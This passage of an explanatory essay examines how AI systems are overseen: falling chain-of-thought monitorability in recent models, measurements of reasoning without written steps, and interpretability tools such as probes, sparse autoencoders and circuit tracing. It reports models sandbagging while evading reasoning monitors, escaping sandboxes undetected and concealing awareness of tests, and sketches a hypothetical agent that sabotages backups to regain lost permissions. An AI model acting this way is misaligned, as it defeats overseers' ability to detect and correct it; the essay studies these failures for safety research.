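More loops improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically. Scores on questions that need little reasoning stopped improving after a few loops, while scores on school mathematics problems kept improving for longer. Geiping and colleagues see it as an advantage that such a model can do reasoning that is hard to put into words, and they hope it will explore several directions at once. But this could also make the model harder to oversee. A developer could ask an ordinary model to write out steps it had skipped,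 but this kind of reasoning might not translate well into text.

Adding ordinary layers also increases the number of unwritten steps, but each new layer brings weights that the developer has to train and store, whereas an extra loop adds only computing time. It is therefore much easier to go from 10 loops to 100 than from 100 layers to 1,000.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had used recurrent depth for part of the model and that AI safety experts were alarmed. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

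OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often produces empty or nearly empty ones. The gap in monitorability is widest at the medium reasoning setting, where Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower on almost every test. OpenAI describes this as a fall in both the need to write reasoning down and the tendency to do so, a distinction made by Korbak and colleagues.

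The tendency also depends on whether Astra is told that a monitor is reading its chain of thought. In one test, OpenAI instructed it to break into a decoy storage system, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was watching, without asking Astra to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every successful attack, because breaking into a storage system is hard to disguise.

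Deliberately bad work is easier to disguise. OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, monitoring their reasoning identified nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Checking the models' actions doesn't help, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming.

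Astra did much worse at hiding reasoning that it needed to write down. OpenAI gave it a programming task along with a secret mathematics problem, and told it to put the answer in its code without a monitor detecting it. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve one of these problems. It could solve them during the programming task, but the monitor detected this every time.

OpenAI is probably too optimistic in inferring that the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. The monitor in this test was looking for mathematics unrelated to the programming task, so any such working gave the model away. The notes a real plan needs may look normal. The server agent could write out which folders are largest and when the next backup runs, as it would for an honest clean-up, and work out in its layers only which folder would be convenient to lose.

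The writing has also become harder to read. AISI, the UK institute, tested Astra before its release and found that it reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors. People can generally follow it, but more of the phrases have no clear meaning. Outside users receive summaries of the reasoning, and in some of AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### Forty minutes of mathematics

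Testers measure how much a model can do without a chain of thought by making it answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can solve. They measure difficulty by how long a person would need. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the typical time people take to complete tasks that the model gets right half the time. If a model solved 80% of ten-minute problems, 50% of 40-minute problems and 30% of two-hour problems, its horizon would be 40 minutes.

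AISI tests models on mathematics competition problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), which contains its latest results, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra solved problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

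The minutes are estimates of how difficult the problems are, not of how long Astra computes, which is seconds at most. They also don't translate directly into steps of reasoning. A student may spend half an hour on dead ends before noticing a trick, while a model that recognises the trick immediately needs only the few steps after it. A result in mathematics doesn't mean that Astra can silently plan everything that would take a person 40 minutes to plan.

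The measurement is also uncertain. In September, OpenAI's system card reported AISI's estimates of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a separate test with a wider range of tasks and got a similar result for Astra, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It says a confident estimate is difficult because Astra solved nearly everything in the test.

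Astra is far ahead of the earlier trend. Redwood Research found that GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Going from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9 takes

log₂(30.9/3.6) ≈ 3.1 doublings,

or about three years' growth between one OpenAI model and the next. The group behind the separate test had forecast 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

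If less of the reasoning appears in writing, overseers have to rely more on watching actions, and AISI found that this has become less effective too. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

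AISI had predicted a decline of this kind in May. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. In December AISI still considered monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

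### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI says Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because its architecture changed. Hours after the first press report about recurrent depth, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said publicly that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. He later attributed the difficulty of monitoring to several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised in training. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

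If Pachocki is right about the depth, Astra is nothing like a model that loops 32 times, which relieved many of the critics. But he compared Astra with GPT-4, and the decline is relative to Sol. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

The separate test of Astra's time horizon is weak evidence that depth matters. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need many steps in a row, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups in which each answer determines the next look-up. Extra loops should help most on these tasks. But better training could produce the same pattern if it led the network to make better use of the layers it already had.

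Evidence from another company supports OpenAI. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Nobody outside Google knows whether that model uses recurrent depth, but if it doesn't, recurrent depth can't fully explain why newer models are harder to monitor.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of what had changed in its training between GPT-5 and Astra, which identified four factors that affect how transparent the models' reasoning is. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the researchers linked the decline in transparency to architecture, training methods, the wish to save computing power and the models' growing ability. This seems to contradict OpenAI's September statement about architecture in the system card, but the study covers a longer series of models, and "architecture" could include ordinary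 changes such as making a network larger. The September statement also concerned how well models can control their reasoning text rather than how much they need to write. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Greater ability probably explains much of the decline, but outsiders can't determine how much recurrent depth contributes. A jump of three doublings suggests that something besides the usual progress changed between Sol and Astra, unless leaked test problems inflated it. OpenAI could better estimate the contribution of recurrent depth by running Astra with fewer loops, if its design allows that, and measuring how well it still solves problems without written reasoning.

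OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying of the two for an overseer. A developer can reject a design that leaves less text, but if the cause is greater ability, every more capable model will be able to solve problems while writing out less of its reasoning, whoever builds it.

The critics worried mainly about future models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but thought companies were in something of a race to the bottom on monitorability, because others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to set up an industry-wide standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research feared that the natural next step was to add loops until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. He had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face,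 and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought the risk of sliding towards many loops was very serious.

### What readable reasoning costs

A company that wanted to keep its models' reasoning readable would have to accept what OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax", which is mainly extra computing. Suppose a company handles ten million requests a day, and its new model uses 500 tokens of reasoning per request instead of the old model's 2,000. The company saves 15 billion tokens a day and its customers get their answers sooner, but it loses evidence about misconduct, which most customers never look at.

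The company that preserves that evidence also bears the cost, though the benefit is spread widely. If one developer keeps its models writing at length and a rival doesn't, the rival can charge less. For this reason, researchers at OpenAI have called for a shared commitment. One of them, Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, wants the leading companies to agree never to build a frontier model that nobody can monitor.

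Not everyone at the company thinks readable reasoning is worth defending on principle. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that a strategy built on it would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. They disagree less than it seems, because an overseer can use chains of thought now without planning to depend on them in five years. Achiam's warning applies to a developer that has no fallback and uses the chains as its main evidence that a model is safe.

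Outside pressure on the companies is limited so far. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper's request for developers to report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice for AI has developers report it to the EU's AI Office. Reporting a decline in monitorability to regulators doesn't prevent it.

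OpenAI goes a little further in Astra's system card, where it promises not to accept more decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't say where the limit is or which test would decide that a model had crossed it. Pachocki wrote at about the same time that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common across the industry. His statement is stronger than the card's, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point.

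Any such limit also depends on measurements that a model may be able to influence. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its cheating on programming tasks harder to detect from its reasoning, the monitor caught less of it, but asking the model to be easier to monitor brought no improvement. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model might use this kind of control to give a false impression of how monitorable it is. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though that model was more successful at evading monitors in some tests, so the company evidently judged this further decline in monitorability to be within the limit.

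## Inspecting the network's internals

Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still takes place in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A developer can record all of these numbers before the model's command takes effect. If tools could translate them into something an overseer understands, the overseer could find a plan that the model had left out of its chain of thought.

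The company that runs a model can easily record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, though customers usually can't. Interpreting them is hard because a large model can produce more than a million for each token, and training doesn't label them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how the network uses them. Even with a good interpretation, an overseer who wants to predict an action has to find the part of the computation that will decide it, and do so before the model acts.

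### Probes

A linear probe, the simplest of these tools, detects one concept that researchers have chosen in advance. To build a probe for cats, they run the model on some texts about cats and some about other things, and save the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the cat texts and low for the others. The program that predicted where Leela's later move would land was also a probe.

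For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ and weights w, the score is the average

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n.

The probe raises an alarm if σ(f + b) > τ. Here b is a constant learned in training, σ converts f + b into a number between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold the developer picks.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* imagines a model with only three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it thinks of cats. Suppose the probe has learned the weights (2, −1, 0.5), with b = 0 and a threshold of 0.7. A token with exactly those activations scores

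2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 1.775,

which σ turns into 0.86, so the probe raises an alarm. If the text has a second token with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), that token scores −0.6. The average falls to 0.59, σ gives 0.64, and the probe stays silent although the cat is still there.

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to catch people asking Gemini, its language model, for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared them with the same model reading each request and judging it. These are the error rates:

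| Type of error | Plain linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that an AI had disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Flagged ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

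The long prompts contained up to a million tokens, mostly computer code, so averaging over all of them drowned out the attack. The improved probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the text, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. The team got the lowest error rate, though with wide error bars, by using the probe's answer in clear cases and sending the doubtful 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google now uses such probes in the public version of Gemini.

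Suppose a service gets ten million short requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. The improved probe would catch about 914 of the attacks but also flag about 70,000 innocent requests, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. The probe is therefore more useful for deciding which requests to examine further than for deciding which to refuse.

The Gemini probes judge what a user is asking for, which is easier than judging what an agent is about to do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors for agents, says that a monitor can have an AUC of 0.998 on a standard test without identifying malicious content. AUC is the chance that the monitor ranks a random bad example above a random good one. For instance, if all the bad examples came from one source, a probe could score highly by recognising that source's formatting. The paper also cites a monitor with an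 AUC of 0.94 whose warnings could make an agent succeed less often when a system acted on them.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of concepts, called features, from the activations. It is designed for networks in which single neurons rarely stand for single ideas. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. If the three neurons read 1, 3 and 2, the only combination that fits is one part cat and two parts bread:

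1 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 3, 2).

Real networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so many combinations would fit the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder favours combinations that use few features. Its first half turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f₁ to fₘ, nearly all of them zero, and its second half rebuilds x from the list. Training minimises

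|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and no strength can be negative. The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label.

Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). Some features responded to deception, power-seeking or flattery, and the researchers could steer the model's behaviour with them.

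Astral Codex Ten reports that enthusiasm for these maps had faded by 2024 or 2025. Different teams mapping the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Lie detectors based on features generally did no better than simpler methods.

Even if a feature's label were correct, an overseer couldn't predict the agent's actions from it alone. If a deception feature became active in the server agent, the agent might be about to deceive the overseer, or it might be reading an email that warns staff about fraud.

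### A rhyme chosen in advance

To predict a feature's effects, an overseer has to know how the network uses it. *Circuit Tracing* describes a way to find out. Researchers build a "replacement model", in which features replace some of the network's less readable parts. They run it on a single prompt and draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others in producing the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they then suppress or add features in the original model and check whether its output changes as expected from the graph.

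In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a replacement model of 30 million features. They asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when they swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento.

They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because a model writes one token at a time, the researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

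When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. This often changed the whole line. For example, after a first line about a silver moon's gentle light, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" or "a lone white rabbit".

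So someone reading the right features could have named two likely endings a whole line in advance. An overseer wants this kind of foresight, but Lindsey and colleagues got it under favourable conditions. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the tool missed them in the rest or because the model sometimes doesn't plan. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the network was doing.

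"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how researchers found a model's plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit" by starting from that word and tracing backwards. An overseer watching the model write wouldn't yet know how the line would end, and would have to pick out the features that mattered from everything else active at the line break before it.

A plan that is visible in the activations may also have no effect on the output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes to detect the upcoming rhyme in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. The probes detected it at the line break in all three, and more clearly in larger models. But when they changed the activations, only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. An overseer using the probes on the other models might often have predicted the rhyme correctly, but would have been wrong about what produced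 it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Reading a graph of features takes an expert. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. One module turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, as The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains. Reinforcement learning rewards the modules when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Leaving out important information makes rebuilding harder, so training favours descriptions that include much of it.

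Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was planning to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, and its reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But the tool's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time. In most of them, the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

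The tool reports suspicion selectively. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the tool found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

Overseers usually predict a model's behaviour from how it behaved in tests, so hidden test awareness makes their predictions less reliable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, edited the reasoning of two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added them. Claude's refusal to blackmail Kyle is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do to a real engineer than its written reasoning suggested.

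The tool can also help find faults that nobody has described. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed without seeing the data that made the model misaligned.

But the descriptions can contain false claims, and they vary with the layer that researchers examine. Training rewards descriptions that are useful for rebuilding the numbers, whether or not they are true. In principle, training could produce a phrase that helps the two modules rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. A recurring theme deserves more trust than a single striking sentence, but researchers still need to confirm it by another method.

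### Whether the concepts are alien

Translating a network's internals into English requires English to have words for what the network represents. In item 33 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky argues that it probably doesn't, because an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He thinks the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would very likely not translate well into human thinking even if people could see what its numbers represent. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says it is very unclear whether this is right, and thinks AI systems might understand roughly the same things as people, only slightly better.

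Lindsey and colleagues found an example that partly supports each of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table to find that the last digit is 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, but the method it actually used is strange, though a person can understand it in a minute.

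Claude learned from human text, so we should expect some overlap between its concepts and human ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a harder test because it learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what AlphaZero's network represents. The overlap may come from the game itself, since it is hard to play chess well without noticing when a king is unsafe.

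AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some and teach them to grandmasters. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

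v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the chosen and rejected lines. Such a v picks out something that the chosen line has more of. Where AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, including some that players already knew and some that applied to only one position. The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games were no better than human games for describing them.

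Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

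| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one line of play, this lets White profitably give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. His or her score on puzzles for this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

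The 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected its move in another afterwards. The ideas behind the concept were familiar, but AlphaZero gave more weight than people do to space and active pieces, and less to material and king safety.

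The study gives some reason to think that experts can understand superhuman concepts once someone finds good examples. It had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles, so the players may have improved partly by learning to look for strange moves. The selection also favoured concepts that are easy to teach. Chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules and a clear measure of success, so the result can't settle Yudkowsky's claim about systems that think about everything.

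The 47% is less encouraging for an overseer who wants predictions. Some of the world's best players had just seen the relevant concepts in use, and they still chose a different move from AlphaZero in more than half of the new puzzles. These puzzles were unusually hard, and the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes before choosing another. Understanding the concept may therefore have helped them consider the right move more than it helped them predict it.

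### Known concepts and unforeseen plans

Developers can already use probes to detect thoughts they know to worry about. According to Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Anthropic uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. In November 2026, the startup Goodfire used a probe that detects cheating during training, to penalise models that opened a forbidden file of answers. Training against any detector risks teaching the model to evade it. Booth also points out that such methods work only for thoughts that researchers have already catalogued.

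Suppose the server agent's overseer has a probe for concealment. If the probe raises an alarm while the agent prepares to delete last week's logs, the overseer can hold the command and investigate. The overseer doesn't need to have foreseen the deletion, because many different plans involve concealment and one probe might detect it in all of them.

Suppose the agent wants to regain permissions it lost last month. It fills a disk with temporary files so that the nightly backup fails, then recommends restoring an older copy of the system that includes its old permissions. Nobody has a probe for this plan because nobody has thought of it, and a smarter agent is unpredictable because it can come up with such plans. A probe for concealment might still raise an alarm, but the overseer wouldn't know from it why the agent filled the disk. If the agent thinks of the plan as ordinary maintenance, there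 may be no concealment for the probe to detect.

Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis about how a model works, but they expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest part of the research, particularly as models become more capable. Circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders can lead researchers to ideas that nobody had in advance, as the rhyming features did.

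These open-ended tools produce far more text than an overseer can read. If an agent's session runs to 100,000 tokens and the tool writes 50 words about each one, the overseer gets five million words for a single layer. Another AI would have to search them, and it might not recognise an important step in a plan it couldn't have made itself.

Like written reasoning, activations contain only what the network has computed so far. The features at the line break showed how one short line would end, but nobody could have used them to predict the model's later poems.

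### What a clean result is worth

An overseer who looks inside a model and finds nothing wrong still has to decide how reassured to be. In item 25 of MIRI's 2022 list, Yudkowsky says that nobody has any idea what goes on inside these networks. He argues that graphs of where a layer focuses its attention don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* objects that Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability while knowing little about the current state of the field. To Christiano, Yudkowsky's position seems to rest mostly on general intuitions, which aren't very persuasive from someone unfamiliar with the subject. Christiano agrees that the problem is hard and that many people are too optimistic, and he would be more sympathetic if Yudkowsky held the same view with moderate confidence. He also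 thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to conclude from a technique's failure that research on it won't help, because future researchers can choose a better version.

Research since 2022 has supported Christiano's point about confidence. Researchers have found a word that a model was planning to write and a suspicion that it didn't mention, which is much more informative than a picture of its attention. But Yudkowsky asked a yes-or-no question, and the tools are much better at finding evidence for "yes" than at justifying "no".

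Lindsey and colleagues are frank about this. They think their method would quite probably miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous only slightly. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful plan, and has a tool that would find such a plan a quarter of the time. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to

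(0.1 × 0.75)/(0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%.

With a tool that finds 99% of harmful plans, it would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody has shown that any current tool is that good, and it would be hard to show because researchers rarely know for certain what a model was planning.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of Gemini's probes, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he argued that it probably won't provide them for superintelligent systems. His earlier belief rested on the idea that a deceptive AI can easily fake its words but not its internal thoughts. He now thinks that accepting this idea means holding interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Tools for reading activations miss things and make errors even when a model isn't hiding anything, and a clever model might learn to arrange its computations so that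 the tools can't follow them.

Nanda's deepest objection concerns proving that something is absent. Networks seem to combine some tidy, understandable mechanisms with a huge number of odd rules and partly learned patterns. Nanda guesses that deception would be one of the tidy mechanisms, but he doesn't know whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it to rule deception out. He is less certain about what might happen if large numbers of AI systems worked on the problem.

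Nanda still wants more of this research. A probe can check everything a model does with little compute and trigger a slower monitor when it finds something. Researchers might also use what they know about a model's activations to make it treat a test as a real situation, then see how it behaves. If that worked on Claude's test awareness, tests would better predict how Claude behaves outside them.

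An extra layer of defence helps more if it fails in different cases from the others. If a chain-of-thought monitor misses 20% of harmful plans, a probe misses 30%, and their failures are independent, 6% get past both. If the probe misses every plan that the monitor misses, 20% still get through. There is some reason to expect their failures to differ, because leaving a thought out of the text doesn't remove it from the activations, which the probe reads.

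## Whether training on human behaviour keeps actions familiar

An overseer who can't tell from a model's activations what it will do may still be able to make a rough guess by knowing where its behaviour came from. Language models learned most of what they know from people's writing, and people are fairly good at guessing what other people will do. A human administrator who has to free disk space will delete old logs, compress something or ask a colleague. If the server agent learned its job from such people, the overseer might expect it to do one of the same few things.

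### The argument from imitation

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system trained to predict what people write and do will act roughly as a person would in its place.
2. People can anticipate what a person would do.
3. A person who became faster or better informed would still act in familiar ways.
4. So people can anticipate what the system will do, even when it is faster and knows more than they do.

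The second premise is too strong, because Vinge's Principle applies to people too. A novice can't predict Kasparov's moves, even though Kasparov is human. People can usually anticipate the range of things someone might do. At best, then, the argument gives an overseer a list of plausible actions and some confidence that the real one is on it.

The third premise also needs care. An agent that works 50 times as fast as a person does 40 hours of work in 48 minutes, so an overseer who could follow any one step may not keep up with all of them. Rare behaviour also becomes more likely over many steps. If one person in 10,000 would do something reckless at a given step, and a model chooses each step by sampling independently from what people would do, the probability that it does something reckless at least once in 2,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%.

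Christiano gives the best version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He finds it plausible that AI systems will learn much of how to think by predicting people, even if language is only "a uselessly shallow shadow of human thought". His reason is that imitation training corrects a model at every token, whereas a model that learns only from results may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback. He also expects AI to build most of its scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise as science, even if the AI's mind were quite different from theirs.

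He thinks AI could transform the world by being fast and cheap. This matters here because such systems might still be worse than people in many ways. He first added that they would make human work on alignment obsolete by the time they transformed the world, but retracted this after a reader objected. He now thinks people would still have plenty to contribute.

In 2022 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world. He also pointed out that developers can use methods that fall between copying each step of human reasoning and rewarding only the final result. Models in 2026 are trained with a mixture of the two, so the argument that training on human behaviour keeps their actions familiar depends on how much of the imitation remains after the rest of their training.

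### Predicting people and thinking like them

Yudkowsky disputes the first premise in item 32 of MIRI's list. He argues that words expose only the surface of human thought, and that no dataset contains the thinking underneath. A chess player may write "the king looks weak" without being able to say how they noticed. A model trained on that sentence has to develop its own way of detecting a weak king. Its judgments may match the player's in the positions people usually write about and differ elsewhere.

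Yudkowsky concludes that imitating human words probably can't produce a powerful system unless the system contains something intelligent enough to figure people out. He says such a system would no longer really think the way humans do. His argument is more convincing about how a model thinks than about what it can do, since models trained mostly on text have become very capable.

In 2023 he added that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author picks 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model reading from left to right sees 8051 first and has to predict the factors. It could try dividing by each prime in order, but 22 primes would fail before it reached 83 and got 97. With 1000-digit primes, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical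 way to factor the product.

Training measures the error on each token as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If each digit is a token, a model that can't factor the product can give most digits of the first prime a probability of only about 1 in 10. Its error is then −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 per digit, or about 2,300 for the whole prime. A model that could factor the product would have almost no error on the prime. If the primes had come before the product, intelligence wouldn't help predict them, because nothing earlier in the text determines them.

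Less artificial texts have the same structure. A scientist writes down a result after running the experiment, but a model has to predict it from the description of the method. So human ability doesn't limit what a model could learn from human text.

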